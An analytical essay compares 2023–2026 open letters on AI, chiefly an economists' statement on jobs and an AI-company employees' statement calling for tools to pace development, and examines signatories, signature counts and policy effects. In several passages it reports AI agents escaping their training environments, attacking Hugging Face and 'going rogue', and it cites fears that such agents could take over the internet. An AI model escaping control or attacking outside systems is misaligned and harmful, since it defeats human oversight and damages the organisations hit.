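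Each statement also depends on a claim outside most of its signers' expertise. Economists can't tell from their own work how fast AI will improve, so the signatures of Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown helped them. AI researchers know how fast their models are improving but have no special expertise in negotiating with China or designing an inspectorate. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed the employees' statement but admitted he did not know what form the tools should take.

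### Adapting to AI or controlling its development

If Congress gave the economists everything they could reasonably want, workers who lost their jobs to AI might get wage insurance and retraining, researchers would have better data, and the tax system would stop favouring machines over people. These changes would not affect which models OpenAI and Anthropic could train, or when. Giving the employees what they wanted might produce trained inspectors and a draft agreement with China, but it would not help workers who had lost their jobs to AI.

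Economic letters mostly assume that AI development will continue and ask institutions to adapt to it or steer it. Silicon Canals points out that the July statement does not call for a pause. Catastrophic-risk letters more often ask for development itself to be stopped or limited or, as in "Pacing the Frontier", for the means to slow it.

The letters differ in aim partly because some harms are easier to repair than others. A government can compensate people after they lose their jobs, even if it does so late and badly, and can improve the scheme the following year. It could not undo a permanent loss of control over AI, so people who fear that outcome want to be able to step in before the dangerous system exists. The economists also expect large benefits from the same progress that threatens jobs. If AI brings "major gains in living standards", it makes more sense to let it develop and support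 the people who lose out than to give up the gains.

There are exceptions in both directions. The 2023 extinction statement names the worst harm, but its signers did not ask for power over anybody. People can also want to restrain AI development without fearing that we will lose control of it. The day after the economists' statement came out, Guggenheim reported that a moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream position among House Democrats. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat on the committee that handles energy, had called for a freeze on data-centre construction in June. A freeze would restrict AI companies far more than anything the employees requested, and a voter could support it just to keep electricity bills down.

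By using the word "steer", the economists also come closer to calling for control over AI development than they do elsewhere in their statement. Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the statement, objects to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence because he thinks it is a plan for displacing workers. If governments steered companies away from general systems and towards specialised tools, they would also delay the kind of AI that the employees fear. This is the best argument that the two letters have compatible aims.

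A gentler kind of steering, in which a government rewards companies for complementing human workers, could work against the employees' aims. Claude complements Cloud well, since one researcher can now run many more experiments, and this would usually please economists who worry about displacement. But those experiments help build the next Claude, so they also speed up the progress that worries Cloud. A government with this policy would have no reason to discourage that.

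Slowing AI development might help with both economic disruption and catastrophic risk. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote in support of "Pacing the Frontier" that it would give society time "to deal with the economic and cultural shocks" of rapid progress. But a two-year delay, for example, would do little for workers unless governments used the time to act.

### Intended readers and actual readers

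The economists' statement lists economists first among those it addresses, but most journalists left them out. Reuters reported a call for "governments and technology leaders" to urgently create policies and institutions, while the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, wrote that "institutions" must act. CMS (2026), an international law firm, wrote that the group wanted governments, businesses and policymakers to prepare. Poets&Quants (2026), a news site about business schools, kept academics on the list and counted 40 business-school professors among the signatories.

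Press coverage changed both the economists' demand and their audience. In half of their last sentence, the economists ask for a better understanding of the economics of AI, but the Reuters summary mentioned only the policies and institutions. Wilson (2026), in *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, presented the statement to human-resources managers as a call for workforce policies, though it proposes none. The economists therefore reached employers in general, although they had addressed only those who run technology companies. That may have been useful, since employers decide whether to retrain a clerk or replace one, but the statement offers no advice on which to do.

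The choice of signatories also suggests the intended audience. Axios noted that several signatories of the economic letter had made policy, including Jason Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief economist, Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, and Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary. Finance ministries and central banks listen to such people. The best-known signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are chief scientists and heads of safety, who have more influence with officials who deal with cyber attacks or biological weapons.

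The employees addressed only the US government, but an international effort also needs heads of government and diplomats. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. No AI company can negotiate an end to an arms race, so the employees appealed to the government instead of their employers, even though two of the employers agreed with them.

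Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, shows how politicians can respond differently to the two subjects. He co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, which held a listening session for members the day after the economists' statement. A senior aide told Guggenheim that the main topics on the agenda were "jobs, energy and child safety". Three weeks later, Gottheimer endorsed the employees' letter in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He cited models that had escaped their training environments and hacked outside organisations, and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", above all for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

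The employees had not asked for mandatory rules. Like the journalists who wrote about the economists, Gottheimer made a modest request sound stronger, or used it to support something he already wanted. His endorsement is still informative because he is a moderate who worries about falling behind China. He has said that the United States needs "to keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead". He could support preparing to slow AI down while wanting to build more data centres, but a demand to stop now would probably have lost his support.

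News coverage of "Pacing the Frontier" varied in the same way. Fortune accurately described a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". Axios wrote of an international framework "capable of throttling AI development", in an article about growing momentum for a slowdown. Axios readers might easily have thought that the employees already wanted to slow down, and some did, but that isn't in the statement.

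Both groups also wrote for their own colleagues. Tom Cunningham, one of the economists' organisers, wanted "a coordinated effort to bring clarity to a confusing situation", which is mainly work for economists. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, hoped people at AI companies in the United States and China would see that everyone else wanted to slow down too, and wrote that this is "when coordination becomes possible". Such colleagues may care more about who signed than about the text.

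### People who signed both

Nearly all the economists were ineligible to sign "Pacing the Frontier", because its organisers wanted employees of frontier AI companies. It is therefore more useful to ask how many AI-company staff on the economists' list also signed the employees' statement. Silicon Canals and The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* together name 13 such staff, including one from OpenAI's foundation.

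Four of the 13 appear in akrolsmir's copy of the employees' list from 28 July:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic
- Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures
- Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI
- Wojciech Zaremba, who leads work on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation

John Schulman of Thinking Machines has also reportedly signed both, which makes five out of 14, or more than a third.

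That is high compared with the share of all staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the first evening, which was about 4 per cent according to a count by Andrew Trask that thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The comparison exaggerates the link between the two letters, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, who were also the people the economists were likely to invite. Fourteen people are also a small sample. But these figures would be surprising if the two statements came from opposing camps.

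The real overlap is probably larger than five. Another 267 employees signed anonymously, and Willison's later count was 190 higher than the first-day total. Reporters named only the most prominent people on the economists' list, which soon grew to nearly 2,000 names.

The company staff who apparently signed only the economists' statement include several whose job is to study AI's effects on the economy: Korinek, Peter McCrory, Maxim Massenkoff and Zoë Hitzig at Anthropic, and Ronnie Chatterji at OpenAI. They may have thought the pace of AI research was outside their field, or they may have signed the employees' letter anonymously. But Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist at OpenAI, is on the employees' list.

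Ball's reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier" would apply equally to the economists' statement. He wrote that he did not know "whether or when" anyone would need to slow AI development, but that failing to plan would be negligent. Someone who reasons this way can easily sign both, since each asks for preparations against something that might not happen.

The two kinds of letter were also connected before July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economists' lead organiser, signed the 2023 extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's list. Yoshua Bengio signed that statement, the pause letter and "We Must Act Now", and Acemoglu signed the pause letter. Unless Brynjolfsson has since changed his mind about the risk, he left extinction out of the economists' statement because it was off topic or would have put people off.

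### What Yann LeCun's signature shows

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, would have been one of the people put off. The reference site Longterm Wiki quotes him as calling fears of an existential threat from superintelligent AI "premature", "preposterous" and "complete B.S." DW noted in 2023 that he was the only one of the three laureates who had not signed the extinction statement. He did sign "We Must Act Now", as Bengio did. (His absence from "Pacing the Frontier" means little, because he had left Meta in 2025.)

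LeCun's position is consistent because AI does not have to escape anyone's control to put people out of work. A perfectly obedient system could replace an accounts department, and employers would probably replace more people with AI they trusted than with AI that sometimes ignored instructions. A letter about economic effects can therefore attract signers who disagree completely about loss of control, while a letter about extinction can attract only those who think extinction is at least possible.

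LeCun was apparently willing to accept existential risk as one item among many, but not as the main reason for a letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names him as a sceptic who nevertheless agreed to the Asilomar Principles of 2017, and one of those 23 principles calls for planning for existential risks.

The economic case for action also has sceptics. Noah Smith, whose position is nearly the opposite of LeCun's, explained why he had not signed "We Must Act Now". He called AI "a very severe security threat" and wanted action against it, but thought that doing nothing might be the right economic policy. If the letter had focused on cyber attacks instead of job displacement, the organisers might have gained Smith's signature but lost those of some labour economists.

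The two kinds of letter also tend to draw different objections. LeCun denies that the danger is real. John Cochrane accepts that AI might have big effects but doubts that governments can improve them. He wrote that the people who steered nuclear power "destroyed it", whereas campaigners for a slowdown cite the international inspection of nuclear facilities as a model for AI. An organiser could answer LeCun with evidence about AI systems, but would need evidence about governments to answer Cochrane.

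The economic focus of "We Must Act Now", the economists' statement, only partly explains its wide range of signatories. Axios thought the organisers had won broad agreement by keeping the statement "tight and vague", and the letters of 2023 support that view. The heads of the leading AI companies avoided the pause letter but signed the extinction statement, which warned of an even more frightening danger but proposed no restrictions. They seem to have cared more about what a letter demanded than about the danger it described. LeCun refused to sign the extinction statement even though it demanded nothing specific, so the danger it described mattered more to him. "We Must Act Now" was easy for both kinds of people to sign because it didn't mention extinction or propose restrictions.

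A letter about catastrophe can still attract varied signatories. Those who signed the Statement on Superintelligence differ mostly in their politics and occupations, but they share a view of the danger. The economists who signed their own statement are also politically mixed but, more unusually, they disagree about AI itself. The Next Web, in *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy*, treated their statement as a confession of ignorance. Economists with opposite forecasts can sign such a confession together if they all admit that they might be wrong.

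### Letters that use both grounds

Many catastrophic-risk letters also include economic arguments. The pause letter's signers asked whether people should automate away all jobs, just before asking about minds that might replace humanity. The preamble to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. Unions and safety campaigners made both kinds of argument in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

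"Pacing the Frontier" makes no economic argument, but a few of its signers made one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic put labour markets second in a list of risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted time to "understand economic and social impacts", among other things. Only a handful of the 70 comments published on the first day mention the economy, and most are about safety, control or the race between companies.

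One explanation for mixed letters is that the two harms have the same cause. AI capable enough to do most people's jobs might also be capable enough to escape human control, so anyone who expects such AI has reason to fear both. Demis Hassabis reasons roughly like this. According to Guggenheim, he wrote on 14 July that AI's impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, a stronger version of the economists' comparison. He went on from this forecast to call for control over development, proposing that a body of technical experts test frontier models and that the tests eventually become a condition of release in the United States. The Decoder noted that he had not signed the economists' statement.

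Fear of job losses and fear of catastrophe do not always go together. The Decoder reported that on the weekend before the economists' statement, Sam Altman said he was "pretty sure" that AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far. By the end of the month he was telling reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down. Altman's two statements are consistent, because the first was about jobs so far and the second was about future dangers. Dario Amodei had also begun to describe automation more as a way to raise productivity than as a cause of job losses, and he then signed "Pacing the Frontier". Company heads also have a commercial reason to sound calm about employment, because their customers' employees hear what they say.

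The other explanation is that organisers include more arguments to widen support. A warning about jobs may persuade a trade unionist who finds superintelligence far-fetched. The safety campaigners who invited unions to New Orleans understood this.

A shared cause cannot be the whole explanation, because catastrophic-risk letters mention jobs much more often than economic letters mention loss of control. "We Must Act Now" does not mention loss of control, and neither did any of the six people the Stanford lab quoted at its release, including Brynjolfsson, who had signed the extinction statement. The 1964 memorandum discussed weapons that could destroy civilisation, but as a separate revolution from automation. This pattern makes sense for organisers, because adding jobs to a letter about extinction brings in new people and drives few away, while a letter about jobs that also raised extinction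 could lose LeCun and perhaps many economists.

Economic and catastrophic fears fit together in one letter because they share a cause, and the search for signatures largely explains which organisers choose to combine them. A fear added to attract signatures can still be sincere, and a reasonable check is whether the letter also asks for something that would address it. A six-month pause in training would have saved very few jobs, but the pause letter's signers also asked for institutions to cope with economic disruption, much as the economists did three years later.

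The Statement on Superintelligence makes no separate economic demand, but its second condition, public consent, means that economic concerns could keep its proposed prohibition in place. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable, voters who expected it to take their jobs could still refuse their consent.

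## What a signature shows

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the 2023 pause letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of it. He valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market, and he did not mean his signature as a vote for a pause.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Vardi gave this explanation to Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For their course paper, *Why They're Worried*, they asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses, then nearly all the other early signatories at MIT, because they could be sure of reaching them. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories in person, and the others filled in forms.

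Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any of the signatories expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They worried more about false information, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. But they all thought AI development was going too fast, and none wanted to leave it entirely to the market.

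Three signers each wanted to reach a different group. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted the attention of regulators because he believed they would make a difference and a thousand signatures would not. James Koppel, who fears extinction, would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously".

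It can make sense to sign a request that you expect to fail. In *Recruitment by Petition*, Carpenter argues that petitions flourish even though rulers often ignore them because activists can use the list of names to identify and find sympathisers, and everyone else can see how many people agree. One of his examples is the American campaign against slavery. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a similar reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier", saying he wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate.

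Other people are much stricter about what they sign. The economist David Henderson, who disliked the word "steer" in "We Must Act Now", wrote on Econlib that he won't sign a text if he disagrees with an important statement in it, even when he supports its conclusion. He opposed a tax on California oil producers but once declined to sign a petition against it because he thought the petition was misleading. His signature is therefore good evidence that he accepts a text, while Vardi's shows only that he was worried about AI. Readers usually can't tell from a list of names how strict each signer was.

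Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and MIT staff were more likely to be emailed than anyone else. The organisers had approached most of the early signatories before publication, so this group may have differed from the tens of thousands who signed later. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that the companies would not stop together, and some signatories may have forgotten that they once had higher hopes. The interviews show that some prominent signatories disagreed with much of the letter, but not how common such signatories were.

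The employees' statement provides some newer evidence, because its website invites signers to explain themselves. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers (about 6 per cent) gave an explanation, and people with strong or unusual views were probably more likely to do so.

### What share of the staff signed

On the first day, "Pacing the Frontier" had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, according to akrolsmir. Andrew Trask calculated his overall figure of about 4 per cent by comparing the number of signatures from each company with the number of its staff listed on LinkedIn. His figures for each company, from thezvi, are in the first three columns of numbers below. The last two columns show how little can be inferred about opinion from those figures.

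| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Share who agree, if half of those who agree signed | Share who agree, if a tenth of those who agree signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 20% | 98% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 4% | 19% |

The calculation assumes that everyone who signed agreed with the statement. The share of staff who agree is then the share who signed, divided by the fraction of agreeing staff who signed. Nobody knows that fraction. If it was a half at Anthropic, a fifth of the staff agreed with the statement, but if it was a tenth, almost all of them did. The fraction probably also differed between companies, so the table can't show for certain that Anthropic's staff were more worried than Google's.

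The staff numbers are rough because LinkedIn counts people who say they work for a company, which can include contractors and former staff, and misses staff without a profile. Trask counted signatures by searching the website for each company's name, so an entry such as Ian McKenzie's, "Research Engineer, Google DeepMind, Google", can be counted twice. The search also included people from other parts of Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, while the staff total appears to cover only DeepMind. The true figure for DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9 per cent.

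A larger problem is that the organisers apparently focused on senior people, and thezvi notes that far more than 4 per cent of the biggest names signed. The list includes a recruiter and a salesman at Anthropic, so it was not only for top researchers. But nobody can separate the employees who refused from those who never heard about it without knowing how many were invited. News coverage added only a modest number of names. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave a total of 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison's count three days later was about a sixth higher than on the first day.

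Employees also had to consider their bosses. At Anthropic the chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so an engineer there risked little by joining them and may have felt some pressure to. At Meta the chief executive attacked his rivals' talk of doom on the same day. The differences between companies may therefore reflect management as much as staff opinion. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, although two of the largest employers on the list had endorsed the statement. Some of them may have feared their employer, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse online.

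A high rate of signing can be just as misleading. In November 2023 the vast majority of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that under Altman their shares would be worth millions of dollars. Many may well have admired him too, but their signatures can't show how many would have backed him if it had cost them money.

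A survey would avoid some of these problems because it records disagreement. An open letter lists only the people who signed, so it doesn't distinguish an employee who read "Pacing the Frontier" and thought it foolish from one who never saw it. A survey can also measure degrees of belief, as Karger and colleagues did when they asked economists how likely rapid AI progress is. A signature on "We Must Act Now" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

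Surveys miss people too, as the students' 143 emails show. But a pollster who draws names at random knows how many people did not reply and can check whether they differ from those who did in, say, age or seniority. An outside pollster could put the employees' statement to a few hundred randomly chosen staff at each company and promise to keep their answers confidential. Until someone does that, the roughly 1,100 signatures from the three companies are best read as a minimum count of supporters, because an unknown number of others agreed with the statement.

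### Checking that the names are real

Even as a minimum measure of support, a list of signatures is only as reliable as the checks on the names. The pause letter carried some false names at first, and its organisers then tightened their checks.

The Future of Life Institute now marks some signatures as "verified", which means it has been in direct contact with the person or has found a public declaration that they signed. Other names get only an email check, automatic filters and a staff review. An email check shows that someone controls an inbox. But anyone can open a free account in a professor's name, and the reviewer then has to notice the impersonation.

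A work address is harder to fake. The Center for AI Safety asked signatories of its 2023 extinction statement to confirm theirs, and some overlooked the email, which delayed publication of their names. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* lets researchers sign through ORCID, a register that gives each researcher a permanent number. The signature then links to the researcher's public profile. People enter much of the profile information themselves, but a long publication record would be hard to invent for one signature.

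For "Pacing the Frontier", the organisers had to establish where signatories worked. Outsiders can look up most of the 867 named signatories, although a few gave only a first name, but they have to trust the organisers about the 267 anonymous ones. The organisers knew the identity of at least one pseudonymous signatory, the OpenAI employee and online commentator Roon. He says he signed with his real name and the organisers decided it would be "cooler" to list him as Roon.

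Organisers can also leave out genuine signatures. The Center for AI Safety published only names above a certain threshold of prominence, because it thought this would give the statement more authority. The length of its list therefore depended partly on that threshold, so readers can't compare it directly with the length of a list open to everyone.

### What economists' petitions reveal about signers

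Researchers have studied economists' petitions for much longer than letters about AI. *Economists’ petitions* (2010), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog run by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, asked readers to help complete a list of such petitions. It also asked whether institutions organise petitions to influence the world, to signal which economists are on their side, or to have an excuse to contact them. Its author had signed one or two but generally disliked doing so, "because I don't understand the game I am playing".

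For *Economist Petitions*, Hedengren, Klein and Milton (2010) collected 35 American petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 6,030 signatories. They classified 15 as increasing economic liberty, such as petitions against trade barriers, 13 as reducing it, such as petitions for a higher minimum wage, and seven as neither. Men's signatures leaned much further towards petitions to increase economic liberty than women's did.

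The researchers were most struck by how few economists signed both kinds of petition. Two of them gave the figures in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The 63 economists who had signed at least eight petitions of the first kind had signed those petitions a total of 564 times and petitions of the second kind five times. Of the 589 who had signed at least three of the first kind, one had also signed at least three of the second.

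Other economists might reject the labels, since a supporter of public health insurance may think it gives people more freedom. Beyer and Pühringer (2019), in *Divided we stand?*, avoided this problem by grouping petitions by how many signatories they shared. They studied 68 petitions and nine sets of endorsements for or against presidential candidates, all from 2008 to 2017, with 6,458 signatories in total. They found two large groups, one liberal in the American sense and one conservative, with 13 petitions in between. The division was sharpest on taxes and public spending.

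An economist's earlier signatures are thus a good predictor of what they will sign next. If someone has signed every petition for lower taxes in the past decade, their signature on a new one is very weak evidence of the merits of that tax cut.

Beyer and Pühringer also show how badly signatures can represent a profession. Surveys find two or three Democrats for every Republican among American economists. Yet 2,450 people had signed something in the liberal group and 1,784 something in the conservative one, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. Conservatives signed more often, so counting signatures would suggest that the profession leaned slightly to the right, with 5,729 in the conservative group and 5,469 in the liberal one.

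Famous economists were unrepresentative in the other direction. Beyer and Pühringer looked separately at 62 signatories who had won a Nobel prize or the John Bates Clark Medal, or had been president of the American Economic Association. Of these, 33 mainly supported liberal petitions, 11 conservative ones and 17 non-partisan ones. The sixteen laureates who signed "We Must Act Now" add prestige to it but are a poor sample of economists.

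Party loyalty can't explain that statement, though. Joseph Stiglitz, one of the laureates who had signed petitions for more government intervention, signed it alongside free-market economists such as Cowen. The closest parallel in Beyer and Pühringer's data is a 2017 letter on the benefits of immigration, signed by 1,469 people, more than half of whom had signed nothing else in the collection. Names are more informative when people sign against habit or for the first time. The same analysis of the AI letters could show which ones attracted new signers and which mostly collected the same names again.

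### Do executives sign for their own benefit?

Critics suspect that company heads sign letters about catastrophe to advertise their products, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. They also suspect these executives of wanting rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. The Next Web calls the second suspicion "a charge, not a proven motive", but says it comes up wherever these letters appear.

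The best evidence that executives may have had other motives for signing is what they did around that time. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* notes that shortly before Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, he suggested to the US Senate that the government license AI developers who could show they had the resources to work safely. He had also threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it "overregulated" AI. The magazine suggested that he might prefer rules about distant dangers, which Congress was not equipped to pass soon, to rules about present ones. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

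*STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, a campaign hosted by Action Network, makes a similar accusation against Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slower pace. The campaigners accuse technology executives of professing concern "while accelerating the very same risks" and ask investors to boycott the sale.

None of this proves that the executives were insincere. Altman could consistently want licences for the most powerful models and dislike the European rules. Musk may have thought that AI was dangerous and that he would build it more safely than others, even though the second belief suited his interests. The company heads' preference for the extinction statement over the pause letter is consistent with caring about publicity, but also with thinking a pause was a bad idea.

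Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have answered some of these charges. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, signed because he agreed with the statement. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he wrote that everyone he knew on the list was sincere, and he suspected that critics look for hidden motives partly because believing the danger is real would be disturbing. His word is useful evidence about his colleagues, but not about the chief executives of other companies. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who does not want AI development to stop, found it the first reasonable letter of its kind because it asks the government for something companies can't do on their own.

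The charge fits ordinary employees poorly. The 267 anonymous signatories got no publicity, and a slowdown might reduce the value of any shares they own. The fear inside the companies is also hard to explain as a performance for outsiders. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, thought doomsday talk was perhaps most pronounced among the companies' own executives and developers. Chief executives may share that fear and still see a commercial advantage in talking about it.

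In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, proposed a test of the signatories' sincerity. She told Fast Company that "we'll know it isn't just theater when they quit their jobs" and unplug the data centres. She compared the signatories to an American president who publicly begs someone to issue an executive order. Geoffrey Hinton had already met the first half of the test by leaving Google. But an executive who sincerely feared AI might well stay if they believed that rivals would carry on regardless, so failing the test doesn't show that the fear is fake.

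It would be more revealing to look at what executives do when competition gives them no excuse. Whatever its rivals do, a company can report its accidents promptly and let outside inspectors see its most advanced models. It can also pause work when something goes wrong. According to thezvi, Altman said on a podcast after the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents that the company had at least partly stopped work to deal with models that did not behave as intended. OpenAI lost time in a race by doing so, which counts in his favour, although a company whose software has just attacked others also has legal reasons to be careful.

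The suspicion that executives signed to hold back rivals is easier to test, because it depends on whom a rule would burden. If a government proposed strict inspections for only the three or four largest developers, executives who wanted to keep out start-ups would gain nothing and would probably lobby against the proposal, while those who feared the most powerful models should accept it. Their lobbying on a real bill like this would be much better evidence of their motives than their signatures.

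## Whether the letters changed anything

On 23 July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would let the government order AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems. The bill was not a response to the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", which came out five days later. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that Lieu's reason was "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue", by which he meant the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill came ten days after "We Must Act Now", but it does nothing about jobs, the subject of that letter.

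A letter could have four kinds of effect, and each needs better evidence than a pair of dates.

| Possible effect | What would show that a letter caused it |
|---|---|
| Someone meets the demand | The people who acted cite the letter, and had no plan to act before it |
| Policy moves | Bills, speeches or minutes cite the letter, and officials were not already working on the same idea |
| Companies change their conduct | Managers or staff name the letter as a reason, and no accident or new rule explains the change as well |
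| Public opinion or press attention shifts | Pollsters ask similar samples the same question before and after, or coverage jumps when the letter comes out and no other AI news explains it |

A citation shows that somebody read the letter and found it useful. But even a citation doesn't prove that the letter changed anything, because politicians like to quote texts that support what they already wanted.

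### 2023: no pause, but a few quotations

The AI companies did not pause. Seven weeks after the date on the pause letter, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. This seems roughly what the signers wanted from OpenAI, but the letter was probably not the reason, since Altman also told the senators that it framed the problem wrongly and that tests and safety standards mattered more.

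The signers had more success with politicians. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published their own open letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit. This is good evidence that the pause letter influenced them, because they named it and made a new proposal in reply.

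The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the summit held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. He had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. When the statement appeared, he said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and on 7 June he announced the summit. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify, but it can't have started his interest. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley warned of possible catastrophic harm without mentioning either letter.

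The extinction statement's most prominent official citation came in September 2023, when von der Leyen read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament. She then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. The statement was a single sentence, which made it easy to include in a speech, though its organisers may not have planned this advantage.

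### 2025: little official response

Days after Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines to the United Nations, Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He was speaking about global governance in general, but his statement also applied to the signers' request.

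Red lines became a much bigger subject in Washington in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Senator Adam Schiff then proposed a bill to write those limits into law. The bill came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and would probably have been proposed without the Global Call.

No government has adopted the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence called for. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill in Congress and Alex Sobel's in the British Parliament come closest. ControlAI helped write Sobel's bill, which was a more direct route to legislation than a letter because it gave a sympathetic politician a text he could introduce.

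### After "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' statement had a better chance of changing their companies' positions, since a few of the signers helped to run those companies. That also makes its influence hard to isolate. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in early June, and that month Dario Amodei complained about slow governments in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Executives' views also influenced at least one of the July signers. Stephanie Chan of Google cited them in support of her own, writing in a comment on the statement's website that many prominent figures, including Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

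On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that started the autumn's calls for a slowdown. He took the title phrase from the employees' statement and linked to it, but he gave two other reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

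Amodei also mentioned the 2023 pause letter, but said only that a pause "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently by themselves or deceive anyone much, so studying their risks was like learning about human psychology from bacteria. This is unusually clear evidence about the older letter's influence, because Amodei knew about its demand, rejected it, and came to support a slower pace three years later for reasons unrelated to its signatures. The employees seem to have given him a phrase and perhaps some confidence that his staff would approve.

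The same attack came up repeatedly at the United Nations later that month. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned after the hack that safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. The July statement or Amodei's essay ten days earlier may have influenced his wording, though "pacing" was by then a common word in the debate.

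The employees had asked the US government to support an international effort. Trump rejected any international scheme that week, and on 29 September he and the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on voluntary domestic standards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the standards include independent audits and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence.

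In September the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. This small step resembled what the employees wanted. A hotline can't slow AI development, but two countries that agreed to pace it together would need a way to tell each other about accidents.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the broader Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later Guterres asked countries for a global framework within a year.

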